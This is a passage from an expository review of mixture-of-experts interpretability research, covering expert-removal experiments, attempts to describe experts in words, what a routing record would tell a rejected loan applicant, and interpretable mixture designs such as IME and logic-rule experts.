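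*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies game-theoretic attribution to the experts of a language model that solved about 65% of a set of school mathematics problems. Removing the 70 lowest-contributing experts, about 27% of the total, reduced accuracy by 14%. Removing a single high-contributing expert reduced it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

Removing an early expert can also change which experts run in later layers, and the measured effect then includes the effect of that change. Ye and colleagues split each hidden state exactly into a part that affects the current gate's scores and a part that cannot. In six models, the part that could not affect the current gate predicted the next layer's top expert about 65% to 75% of the time, compared with about 35% for the other part. They conclude that experts prepare the signal for the next gate. Attention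 also changes the hidden state between gates, so the predictions alone do not show how much of this preparation the experts do.

The same split explains exactly why the gate chose an expert, but most people could not use the explanation. The hidden state matched that expert's coefficients better than those of the experts left out. A few of the largest numbers in the hidden state account for much of this. Ye and colleagues could predict the top expert 38% to 78% of the time from only the 2% of positions with the largest values, compared with 1% to 4% from random positions. Training sets the coefficients, which depend on load balancing as well as on which experts did well.

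### Removing experts from trained models

Removing one expert for one token usually changes little. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether common statistics identify the experts that matter in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The statistics were how often the gate selects an expert, its average gate weight, and the average size and variability of its activations. At each of 200 positions in a text, they removed the selected expert that ranked highest on a statistic, without substituting another, then restored it and did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic were a good guide, removing the highest-ranked expert would harm the prediction more. Across 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic, no difference passed both of their significance tests.

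The gate weight for the particular token did better, but only in OLMoE's last layer, where the average difference was 0.23 standard deviations. Engmann and colleagues take this as evidence that their method can detect a real effect. But they dismissed a nearly identical result for another statistic as noise because it passed only one of the two tests, and the gate-weight result also passed only one.

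Gate weight is a better guide to the size of an expert's output than to its effect on the prediction. In Qwen1.5-MoE, gate weight had correlations of 0.56 to 0.74 with how much an expert changed the layer's output, but the size of that change had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.39 with the effect on the model's final scores.

Engmann and colleagues also removed seven of the eight experts selected in a layer of OLMoE, leaving only the one with the lowest gate weight. In the five earlier layers they tested, this raised the average loss by at most 0.083, equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct next token by 8%. In the last layer, it raised the average loss by 0.431, equivalent to a 35% cut. Even there, the loss hardly changed for most tokens, but for the worst-affected 5%, the probability of the correct token fell to about a fourteenth of its original value or less. An average effect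 near zero therefore does not show that the experts were irrelevant to a particular prediction.

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) argue in *MoE Lens* that a prediction depends mostly on the expert with the highest gate weight. Their main model, DeepSeekMoE, selects six of 64 experts for each token and also has two that always run. Using only the top expert of the six raised perplexity by just 5%, and the hidden state stayed close to the one produced with all six (cosine similarity of up to 0.95).

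The similarity is weak evidence, because both hidden states include everything that earlier layers added. Suppose that earlier part has length 10, and two experts each add a vector of length 1, at right angles to it and to each other. The two resulting hidden states have a similarity of 0.99, although the experts' outputs have nothing in common. The small rise in perplexity is better evidence that the model can work without the other five experts. But OLMoE performed nearly as well in its earlier layers with only the lowest-weighted of its eight experts, so the experts may be redundant.

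Athmaram and colleagues found no clear effect when they removed a single expert from Qwen3-30B-A3B. They identified the experts that the gate most often selects for religious words, then removed one of them where the gate had selected it. The probability of religious words fell by 0.09 percentage points more than when they removed a comparable expert, well within the margin of error.

Forcing the model to use particular experts had much larger effects. Athmaram and colleagues raised the gate's scores so that a colon in computer code went to experts that usually process colons in clock times. The share of digits in the following text rose from 9% to 79%. When they forced random experts instead, it was 2%. Forcing the religion experts on neutral sentences made religious words seven times as probable as forcing random experts did, but the probability was still below 1% and the generated text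 hardly changed.

The forced experts had gate weights of about 0.96, whereas the top expert normally has about 0.42. When the researchers set the religion experts' weights to 0.42, religious words were still 3.5 times as probable as in the unmodified model. The effect disappeared at 0.125, which is an equal share among eight experts. An expert can therefore be capable of shifting a prediction without being necessary for it.

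The same few experts are necessary for almost any answer. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its average score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell from 69.4% to 4.0%. Removing ten such experts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, cut its average from 75.6% to 1.8%, while removing ten at random left it at 75.5%.

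Removing these experts damages the model by disrupting attention. In Qwen3, they add extremely large values to the hidden state of the first token, and later tokens then direct much of their attention to it. Removing the experts reduced that attention by about 90%. Su and colleagues found the same experts at work whatever the subject of the text, so their importance does not explain why a model gave one answer rather than another.

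*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports a similarly broad effect when the most heavily used experts are removed from a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy on a test of many academic subjects fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. The share of questions that got no answer rose from 3% to at least 36%, so much of the damage was to the model's ability to answer at all.

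Removing experts can also have more specific effects. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looks for the experts behind a single fact using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Switching those experts off made the model fail the question more often than switching off random ones did, by about 30 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and more than 40 in GLM-4.5-Air. GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer 69 of the 381 questions in any language.

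A single expert can also have a specific effect, at least in a small research model. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), removing one expert cut the probability that "brain" would follow "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%, the strongest effect of any single expert in the study.

In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for influential experts by changing each expert's gate score by one unit, rather than removing the expert, and measuring how far the model's predicted probabilities moved. They call those with the largest effects "driver experts" and found their influence strongest in the middle layers of three models.

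Reducing the driver experts' gate scores lowered DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy at recognising emotions in dialogue from 60.8% to 51.5%, and Mixtral's from 51.4% to 44.1%. Hu and colleagues conclude that driver experts matter more than domain experts, which the gate selects mainly for one type of text. But reducing the domain experts' scores lowered Mixtral's accuracy slightly more, to 43.1%.

Raising one expert's gate score also takes weight away from the other experts. In the example with A and B, B's direct effect is positive, but raising its score by one unit lowers the margin from 0.85 to 0.73 because A loses weight. Hu and colleagues' measure would register this as influence without showing whether B's output had helped.

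Whole experts may also be the wrong unit for assigning credit. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks individual neurons by their importance to a domain. Removing the 10% most important for computer code reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in all six models studied. Removing the same number of unimportant neurons lowered scores by less than five points. This comparison is an easy test to pass, since removing important neurons of any kind would probably do more harm than removing unimportant ones. A stricter control would remove neurons equally important to some other domain.

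### What a routing record would tell an applicant

Suppose the lender replaces its two classifiers with a language model like Qwen3-30B-A3B and gives a rejected applicant a routing record that lists the selected experts and their gate weights for every token and layer. A 1,000-token application would produce 384,000 entries.

The applicant could learn from the record which experts ran. With other people's records, the applicant could also learn whether similar applications went through the same experts. An auditor with access to the model could rerun the application and check that the record was accurate.

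The applicant could not learn from the record which experts determined the decision. The record leaves out the experts' outputs, so it shows neither the size of those outputs nor their direct effect on the decision. Measuring the effect of removing an expert requires running the model again. The expert numbers and weights also do not show why the gate chose those experts.

The record also would not show whether a particular fact, such as the applicant's postcode, affected the decision. Two applications that differ only in postcode could go through the same experts in every layer and still get different decisions, because the experts would receive different hidden states. This is plausible because Ye and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, most of the information about which token the model is processing is in the part of the hidden state that cannot affect the gate.

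The applicant would learn more if the lender reran the model with a different postcode or a higher income and reported whether the decision changed. That test requires no information about experts. But with the original two classifiers, even a short routing record could be useful. An employed applicant who found that the self-employed classifier had a weight of 0.9 could challenge that specific error, and the lender could check it by running the employee classifier.

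## Whether experts can be described in words

A rejected loan applicant could learn something from a routing record if each expert number in it came with an accurate description, such as "closes brackets". In 2026, several research groups tried to describe the experts in language models, and they disagree about how far this is possible. Herbst and colleagues find that most experts do one narrow task. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde find that each expert serves many unrelated purposes. Ye and colleagues propose describing sequences of experts instead of single ones, and Wang and colleagues doubt that the choice of experts follows patterns people would recognise.

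### Few experts for whole subjects

Large language models seem to have few experts for subjects such as chemistry or law, which would be the easiest kind to describe. Lasy and colleagues traced about 10 million tokens through gpt-oss-20b, drawn from 16 collections that included legal texts, scientific papers and computer code. An expert that does not specialize would get 5% of its tokens from a collection that makes up 5% of all the text. Most pairs of expert and collection were close to this neutral rate, although a few experts received far more code or scientific text than average.

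Expert specialisation also differs between models. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) notes that Mixtral's developers found little specialisation by subject, while OLMoE's found clearer patterns. It argues for studying the gate's choices for particular inputs and layers instead of giving each expert one fixed label.

*The Illusion of Specialization* reports that a small "standing committee" of experts dominates in every subject. The researchers sorted multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, the humanities, and business and law. They averaged each expert's gate weight within each domain and looked for experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the domains. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each layer's committee had one to five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts held 70.5% of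 the gate weight.

The top experts for different domains also overlapped by about 87% on average. This measure divides the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one, so two sets of eight that share seven overlap by 7/9, or 78%.

These figures may depend more on how the questions end than on their subjects. By default, the researchers read the gate weights only at the last token. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, for example with "Answer:", so the gate is likely to assign similar weights there. Load balancing also makes it unlikely that four of the 64 experts carry 70% of the weight across all tokens.

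In a second test, on web text in ten languages, the researchers again found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but most of the members were different. Across the 14 layers the researchers list, only eight of the 28 committee members also belonged to the same layer's committee for exam questions. Chance would give about one, so a few experts probably do serve almost any text. Membership also depended on the settings. When the researchers made OLMoE run six experts per token instead of eight, only 39% of the original members stayed on the committee.

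They suggest that the committee handles grammar and the framing of questions, because tokens such as "the", "which" and "suppose" went to its members in several domains. Accuracy collapsed when they removed committee members, but they did not remove other experts for comparison. Wang and colleagues propose that such committees arise because texts on every subject share grammar and so have partly similar hidden states.

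### One narrow task per expert

Herbst and colleagues agree that few experts cover a broad subject, but argue that a single sentence can describe most experts. One expert in a late layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. Another completes chemical names with endings such as "-amine". A third expands abbreviations from role-playing games, such as "DR" to "Damage Reduction". In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert deals with the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

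An expert's neurons are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. In ordinary language models, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one concept. One argument is that an expert might have fewer concepts to represent, and less need to share neurons among them, because it processes only some of the tokens.

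To test this, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that use a few neurons to predict whether a token is an example of a concept. They tested 12 models, with and without experts, on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of LaTeX and program code. For each concept, the probe used the neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples.

The probes were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true examples that it finds). Probes that used one neuron from an expert often scored close to 1. Probes on ordinary networks scored much lower and needed more neurons to reach similar scores. Probes on OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, scored higher than those on an ordinary model from the same family that uses 7 billion. Individual neurons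 also matched single concepts more closely in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth of its experts at a time, than in Mixtral, which runs a quarter.

The comparison favours experts, though. For each concept, the researchers report the best expert in the best layer, so Qwen3-30B-A3B had 6,144 candidates, while an ordinary model had one per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens the gate sent to it. Out of 5,000 tokens, an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 310, leaving fewer than 80 for the test. With so many candidates and such small tests, some experts would do well by luck.

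The gate's routing may also account for part of the probe's score. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept has an F1 of 0.95, unless the researchers rebalance the sample.

To describe each expert, Herbst and colleagues collected the 20 passages in which its weighted output was largest, along with the words that the output made more probable. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, summarised this evidence in one sentence. The same model then received the sentence and 20 other passages, ten in which the expert was active and ten in which other experts from its layer were active. It had to identify the expert's ten passages using only the description. The F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts, and the test covered every expert in 14 layers of three models.

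The researchers also tested the descriptions on new sentences, 20 for each of 30 experts in OLMoE. One was "We need to address the elephant in the room", where the expert, according to its description, should run on "the" and make "room" more probable. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that most raised the target word's score. The gate left an expert out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts.

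That 80% is weaker evidence than it appears. OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts at a time, so the gate leaves out an average expert 87.5% of the time anyway. Ranking among the top eight also means little more than being selected. Still, the test shows that the gate selects an expert much more often for sentences that fit the expert's description. It can't show what else the expert does, because every sentence came from a description.

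Herbst and colleagues also measured specialisation without using descriptions. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related words and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, experts differed from the average much more with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects.

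Some increase was almost certain, because splitting categories rarely lowers this measure. An expert that promotes "bee" but never "horse" may look ordinary when both words count as animals, but specialised when they count separately. An expert with twenty unrelated narrow tasks would also score higher with 5,000 clusters, so the result does not show that each expert has only one task.

### Many unrelated features per expert

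Lasy and colleagues argue that experts have many unrelated tasks. One expert in their study handled herbs and spices as well as preprocessor directives in the programming language C. Another handled medical conditions and electronic components.

To find such combinations, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few items from a very long list:

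hidden state ≈ constant + a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂ + a₃·d₃ + …

Each item on the list is a feature. Its direction dⱼ is fixed after training, and its strength aⱼ changes from token to token. OLMoE's hidden states have 2,048 numbers, and its autoencoders had 32,768 features, of which only 32 could be active for any one token. Each autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the hidden state accurately. Because it can use so few features at once, many of them come to match something recognisable, such as the names of herbs.

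The usual gate is linear, so each active feature adds to an expert's score in proportion to the feature's strength. This lets researchers estimate how much a feature contributed to the gate's choice. Suppose a feature has a strength of 2, and each unit of strength adds 0.5 to expert A's score and 0.1 to the score of the best expert that the gate left out. The feature then adds 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8 to A's lead over that expert. If A's total lead was 0.6, A would have trailed by 0.2 without the feature and would not have run.

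For each expert, Lasy and colleagues ranked features by how much more they contribute on tokens the gate sends to that expert than on other tokens. They assigned each feature to at most one expert and took each expert's top 20. A language model described every feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. They reasoned that if an expert had a single domain, all 20 of its features would fall into one cluster. On average, the 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Twenty random choices from 50 equal clusters would fall into 16.6 on average.

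By this count, the experts are about a third of the way from chance to a single domain, but both ends of the scale are doubtful. A specialist in medicine might have features in separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and treatments, so even a clear domain could produce a count of three or four. The chance figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. If ten of the 50 clusters held 70% of the features, random choices would fall into only 13.3 clusters, and the experts would look closer to chance. Assigning each feature to just one expert may also raise the count, because it divides related features among the experts that share them.

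The researchers offer two reasons why unrelated features would share an expert. Features that rarely occur together, such as herbs and C directives, can use the same neurons without interfering. Load balancing over small batches also pushes unrelated subjects onto the same experts.

A language model wrote a description of each expert from examples for 45 of the expert's features. The examples for each feature included passages in which the gate chose the expert and others in which the feature was active but the gate did not choose the expert. Comparing the two helps to show what else must be present for the gate to choose the expert. A second language model then used the description to judge whether the gate had chosen the expert for at least one token in each of 100 passages. The gate had done so in 15 of them. The table gives the average F1.

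| Source of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Passages with the expert's largest outputs | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The second row uses the method of Herbst and colleagues, which scored above 0.8 in their own test. Much of the difference comes from how the tests were set up. With ten positive and ten negative passages, always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.26 when only 15 passages in 100 are positive. Herbst and colleagues also took their passages from places where the expert was most strongly active, while Lasy and colleagues counted any token that the gate sent to it. In Lasy and colleagues' stricter test, 19% of the one-sentence descriptions for OLMoE were so narrow that they scored zero.

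The best descriptions are still rough. For gpt-oss-20b, their precision was about 0.47 and their recall about 0.64. If 15 of 100 passages were positive, the judge would pick out about 20 and be right about 10 of them. The descriptions are also long, and adding detail helps less and less. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to a description and only about 0.03 to its score.

The gate's choices are easier to predict from numerical feature strengths than from verbal descriptions. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier that received the strengths of all the active features predicted the gate's choices with an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for predictions from the token alone. In a later layer, a classifier limited to one active feature per token reached 0.28, and one that received all 128 reached 0.79. This suggests that the gate responds to many features at once, which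 helps to explain why short descriptions miss so much. The method depends on the quality of the autoencoder that produces the features. In one layer where the autoencoder reconstructed hidden states poorly, its features predicted the gate's choices less well than the largest values in the hidden state did.

### Describing paths instead of experts

Even if single experts are polysemantic, a sequence of them may have a clear meaning. Suppose one expert handles herbs and C directives, and an expert in the next layer handles herbs and sports. A token that passes through both is probably about herbs. Ye and colleagues therefore propose describing the path a token takes through the experts, rather than each expert separately.

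In a comparison of 500 paths of the colon through Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons that mark a variable's type in program code followed visibly different paths from those that introduce a list or separate hours from minutes. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* gives a similar example from a small research model, where the expert sets for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "the central bank" overlapped by only 14% in the first step. Both examples show that context affects the gate's choice, but not which part of the context matters, since colons in code differ from colons in ordinary prose in their neighbours as well as their function.

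The main experiment used their split of the hidden state into a part the gate can read and a part it cannot. Suppose a hidden state is (3, 4) and the gate computes all its scores from the first number. The readable part is then (3, 0) and the unreadable part is (0, 4). Changing the 4 to 40 would not change any score. In gpt-oss-20b, hidden states have 2,880 numbers, but a gate with 32 experts can respond to at most 32 directions in that space.

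Ye and colleagues sorted tokens into 32 clusters at each of nine middle layers, using the readable part of the hidden state, the unreadable part, and the whole state separately. In each version, they grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers. Automated scoring rated at least 95% of the groups as interpretable in all three versions, so the readable part did not produce notably clearer groups.

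Ten tokens from a group included 4.3 distinct tokens on average when the groups were based on the readable part of the hidden state, 1.1 when they were based on the unreadable part, and 1.4 when they were based on the whole state. Groups from the unreadable part mostly repeated one word, while those from the readable part tended to contain different words with related meanings. Actual expert paths also grouped different words with related meanings. One path in gpt-oss-20b contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained Adidas, McDonald's and the Chinese name of the computer maker Lenovo.

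Tokens are easier to sort into clear groups when there are many groups. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, and Ye and colleagues sorted only about 10 million tokens. Tokens that share the same expert in nine layers in a row are likely to be alike in some way. A full set of path descriptions could also be far too long to use. Ye and colleagues did not report how many descriptions would cover most of a text, or how single experts score on the same test. They also followed only the top expert in each layer, although gpt-oss-20b runs four per layer.

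The claim that the gate mostly ignores which word it is processing also needs qualifying. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a network to reconstruct text from expert selections alone, and it correctly identified 91.2% of tokens in 32-token sequences. The two findings are compatible because Ye and colleagues found that gates in the first and last layers do respond to the particular token, and Nuriyev and Kulp's network could also use the selections for neighbouring tokens. Still, a complete routing record contains nearly all of the wording as well as whatever it shows about meaning.

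### The same problem, different experts

Wang and colleagues doubt that experts can be given a stable description, because specialisation depends on hidden states that researchers do not yet understand. They support this with cases in which the gate's choices differ from what a person would expect.

In one experiment, researchers ran solutions to 30 competition math problems, written by 60 language models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the work. When two different models solved the same problem, the expert sets for their solutions overlapped by about 60%. The overlap was at least as high when one model solved two different problems, and much higher when one model solved the same problem repeatedly.

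Which model wrote a solution thus mattered about as much as which problem the solution addressed. A person could perhaps describe how the models' solutions differ. One model may write mostly formulas and another mostly sentences, so an expert that closes LaTeX brackets would run more often on the first model's solutions, whatever the problem. The result is evidence against describing experts by the content of a problem, but weaker evidence against describing them by narrow tasks, as Herbst and colleagues do.

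Wang and colleagues also found that the experts used on a prompt do not predict those used on the answer. They gave a model called Ling-mini pairs of similar prompts, such as requests to explain the same idea in plain words and in mathematical terms. The model used nearly the same experts for both prompts in a pair. As it wrote its answers, the experts it used stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others.

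In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost identical experts for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. When the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the model's loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but its loss on answers rose substantially. They suggest that the last layers are already preparing the output, and this model begins its answers in much the same way whatever the question. Removing the special formatting that marks a conversation reduced the effect, and ERNIE-4.5, which was not trained for long reasoning, showed no comparable effect.

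A description of an expert based on prompts may therefore not hold for answers. In the last layers, the description may also have to refer to what the model is about to write rather than the token it is reading. Herbst and colleagues' descriptions partly allow for this because they include the words that an expert makes more probable.

None of these experiments tested a description of an individual expert. Wang and colleagues compared overall expert use, but not which tokens went to each expert. Two solutions could use the same set of experts for entirely different tokens, or use different sets that do similar work.

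### Image experts and continuous features

In image models, researchers can check whether an expert responds to the same things that the gate sends it. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained small networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts, two of which run on each image. The training images had no labels, so the experts were not trained to divide them by class.

The gate's choices suggested that some experts specialized in classes such as trucks, birds and planes. The researchers then bypassed the gate and ran every image through every expert to find which images produced each expert's largest outputs. On a set of images from ten classes, one expert seemed to respond to deer. On a more varied set with 1,854 kinds of object, the same expert responded most to grainy textures, which the deer photographs also had.

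The second set comes with ratings on 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related", "metallic" and "spiky", which other researchers derived from millions of human judgments of similarity. In the four-expert model, the gate's score for one expert depended most on whether an object was animal-related, powdery or food-related. The size of that expert's output depended most on fine-grained and repetitive patterns. For all four experts, the gate's score was not linearly related to the size of the output.

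Tangtartharakul and Storrs conclude that continuous features describe experts better than classes do. They give good evidence that the gate's choices alone can mislead, but their 66 dimensions leave most of the experts' behaviour unexplained. The dimensions accounted for 42% to 54% of the variation in the gate's scores and only 13% to 20% of the variation in the size of the experts' outputs. The output measure also includes images that the gate would never have sent to the expert, so some of those responses would not occur when the model runs normally.

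In ten separately trained models of each size, the experts tended to fall into the same two groups, one for living and irregular things and the other for artificial and geometric ones. A broad description like this may therefore apply across trained models, even when finer ones do not.

### Where the views conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, so conflicting results can both be correct. Suppose the gate sends an expert 1,000 tokens. Fifty are closing brackets, and the expert's weighted output for each has a length of 10. The other 950 are of many kinds, and the output for each has a length of 1. The description "closes brackets" would do very well in the test by Herbst and colleagues, because the largest outputs all come from brackets, but badly in the test by Lasy and colleagues, because it covers only 5% of the tokens.

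The underlying disagreement is over how much of an expert's work a short description leaves out. In the example, the bracket outputs have a total length of 500 and the 950 other outputs have a total length of 950, so most of the expert's output is unrelated to brackets. Herbst and colleagues' view holds only if the strongest moments represent most of what an expert contributes. For Lasy and colleagues to be right, the expert must change the remaining tokens enough to matter to the model. Neither group measured whether these conditions hold.

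Ye and colleagues disagree less with Lasy and colleagues. Both regard single experts as polysemantic, and *RouterInterp* suggests that paths may be easier to interpret. To make an expert's number meaningful, one group adds the features that are active at one layer, and the other adds the choices made at other layers.

The views of Ye and colleagues and Wang and colleagues are harder to reconcile. If gates in the middle layers respond to a token's function and largely ignore its wording, we might expect two correct solutions to the same problem to use similar experts there. But Wang and colleagues found the same low overlap in every layer. The solutions may have differed in function as well as wording, for example because some models check their work more often. Comparing a solution with a close paraphrase would help separate the effects of function and wording.

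### A test on one model

OLMoE would suit a direct comparison because Herbst, Lasy, Ye and their colleagues have all studied it. Researchers could randomly sample from all the tokens that the gate sends to an expert and sort them by the size of the expert's weighted output. They would then score each kind of description separately on the top 1% of tokens, the next 9%, the next 40% and the rest. The descriptions should be equally long, and every band should have the same share of positive passages.

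If experts do one narrow task, a one-sentence description should stay accurate until the outputs become too small to matter. If they serve many unrelated features, it should fail soon after the top 1%, while a list of features with the same number of words should stay accurate for longer. To test paths, the researchers could add the experts chosen in neighbouring layers and check whether this improves the descriptions more than dividing the tokens into equally small groups by some other method.

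The sample should include prompts as well as answers by several language models, and the researchers should write the descriptions without using the answers by some of those models. If Wang and colleagues are right, even the best descriptions will be much less accurate on the answers left out.

Removing the expert would then show whether an accurate description also covers what the expert contributes. For the bracket expert, the researchers would compare the effect of removal on brackets with the effect on other tokens where the expert had the same gate weight. If the predictions worsen equally for both, "closes brackets" describes when the gate chooses the expert but not what the expert does for the model.

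## Mixtures built to be explained, and what they give up

Some researchers have designed mixtures to be easier to explain from the start, by making the experts, the gate, or both readable. Suppose the lender's new model has twenty experts, each a short formula, and a neural network as its gate. A rejected applicant can check the formula that expert 7 applied, but can't find out why expert 7 handled the application. If the gate is a short formula and the experts are neural networks, the applicant can learn that the application went to expert 7 because of irregular income, but not what expert 7 did with the application.

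### Experts as short formulas

*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) introduces IME, a mixture design for tables of data and time series. Each expert is a linear formula or a soft decision tree, which sends an input down all its branches in different proportions. The gate is either a linear formula or a neural network, and only the expert with the highest score runs. For time series, the gate also receives the experts' recent errors.

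With a linear gate and two linear experts, the whole model fits in four lines. One example predicts electricity consumption from three earlier values, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the experts' past errors, e₁ and e₂:

score of expert 1 = −0.05x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.90x₃ + 0.38e₁ − 0.06e₂

score of expert 2 = −0.03x₁ + 0.11x₂ + 0.08x₃ + 0.23e₁ + 0.05e₂

prediction of expert 1 = −0.049x₁ − 0.29x₂ + 1.17x₃

prediction of expert 2 = −0.081x₁ − 0.23x₂ + 1.13x₃

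If all three earlier values are 1 and the past errors are 0, the scores are 0.88 and 0.16, so expert 1 runs and predicts 0.831. Expert 2 would have predicted 0.819, so the choice hardly matters here. Ismail and colleagues define the past errors as squared errors, which are never negative, and each extra unit of error by expert 1 increases its lead over expert 2 by 0.15. This is odd, because a mistake should presumably make the gate less likely to choose that expert. Readers can see the exact effect in the formula, but not the reason for it.

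The forecasting models in the main tests are much larger. Each model has ten experts, and each expert uses 336 past values, so the experts alone have at least 3,360 coefficients.

The next table shows the typical error (root mean square) when Ismail and colleagues predicted daily sales at 1,115 Rossmann stores.

| Gate | Experts | Inputs handled by readable experts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One linear formula | 100% | 1,499 |
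| None | One soft tree | 100% | 1,181 |
| Linear | 20 linear formulas | 100% | 1,299 |
| Linear | 20 soft trees | 100% | 821 |
| Neural network | 20 linear formulas | 100% | 671 |
| Neural network | 20 soft trees | 100% | 548 |
| Neural network | Soft trees and a neural network | 43% | 452 |
| None | One neural network | 0% | 458 |

With soft trees as experts, making the gate readable raised the error from 548 with a neural gate to 821 with a linear one. A neural gate can do much of the predicting itself through its choice of formula. In an extreme case, each of the twenty experts would output a constant, such as "5,000 sales", and the gate would pick the right one. Every expert would be readable, but the explanation for each prediction would lie entirely in the gate, which is not.

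The mixture that matched the plain neural network sent 57% of the inputs to an opaque network. An extra gate first sent each input either to that network or to the readable experts, and a training penalty controlled how often the gate used the network.

On other tasks, fully readable mixtures lost little or no accuracy. One task was to predict which customers would leave a telephone company. A mixture of two linear formulas with a linear gate ranked a customer who left above one who stayed 86.0% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a neural network. But a single regression formula reached 84.9%, so there was little room for a neural network to improve on it. On several time series, one linear formula also beat most of the neural networks. On the Rossmann data, by contrast, a single linear formula had more than three times the neural network's error.

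In a user study, 15 people predicted whether a given change to the input would raise, lower or not affect a sales forecast. They were right 69% of the time with IME's explanation and 42% of the time with one from SHAP, a common method for estimating how much each input feature contributed to a neural network's output. Guessing would give 33%. The two explanations described different models, and people may find a formula easier to predict than a neural network. The IME version in the study also had a linear gate, which made its forecasting error at least 1.8 times the neural network's.

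### Logic rules and the images left over

In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) replace a trained image network piece by piece. They first train detectors that use the network's features to recognise concepts such as "grey legs". The first expert then learns logical rules over these concepts that reproduce the network's answers on part of the data. A new network learns to handle the images that the expert does not cover, a second expert takes over part of those, and this repeats until the experts cover at least 90% of the images or the last network's accuracy falls below 70%.

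A gate before each expert either keeps the image for that expert or passes it on. If the first three gates keep an image with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the image has a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 in the third expert's training. After training, an image goes to the first expert whose gate gives it a probability of at least 0.5, which is the third expert in this example.

Several experts can recognise the same class by different rules. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert's rule used a solid belly pattern, another's used a multicoloured back and a third's used grey legs. The gates receive the same concepts as the experts but are neural networks, so there is no rule explaining why a particular warbler went to the grey-legs expert. There is also no explanation of how the concept detectors found grey legs in the picture.

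In seven tests on birds, animals, skin lesions and chest X-rays, the experts covered 90% to 98% of the test images. The complete system, including the last network, scored 2 to 5 points lower than the original network in every test. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts match the original network, but they compare the experts' scores on only the images the experts covered with the original network's scores on all images.

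One of the largest losses looks avoidable. On AwA2, a vision transformer named 99% of the animals correctly, while the complete mixture named 94%. The experts handled 94% of the photographs with 97% accuracy, so the last network, which handled the rest, must have been right on only about half of them. The original transformer makes so few mistakes that it must get at least three quarters of those same photographs right, even allowing for rounding. Ghosh and colleagues report that their original networks also did badly on the leftover images, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Returning those images to the original transformer would probably have been better here.

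The rules describe the concepts the experts use. On the bird images, setting the ten most important concepts to zero lowered accuracy by 53%, compared with 28% and 42% for two models that used a single set of rules. Correcting 20 concepts by hand on the harder images raised overall accuracy from 91% to 96%.

The rules also showed that a network that separated waterbirds from land birds was relying on the background. It was right on 96% of waterbirds photographed on water but only 67% of those on land, and the rule for one misclassified waterbird included "forest". After the researchers retrained the network to ignore backgrounds and extracted new experts, accuracy was 89% to 91% in both settings.

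### Monet's 262,144 experts per layer

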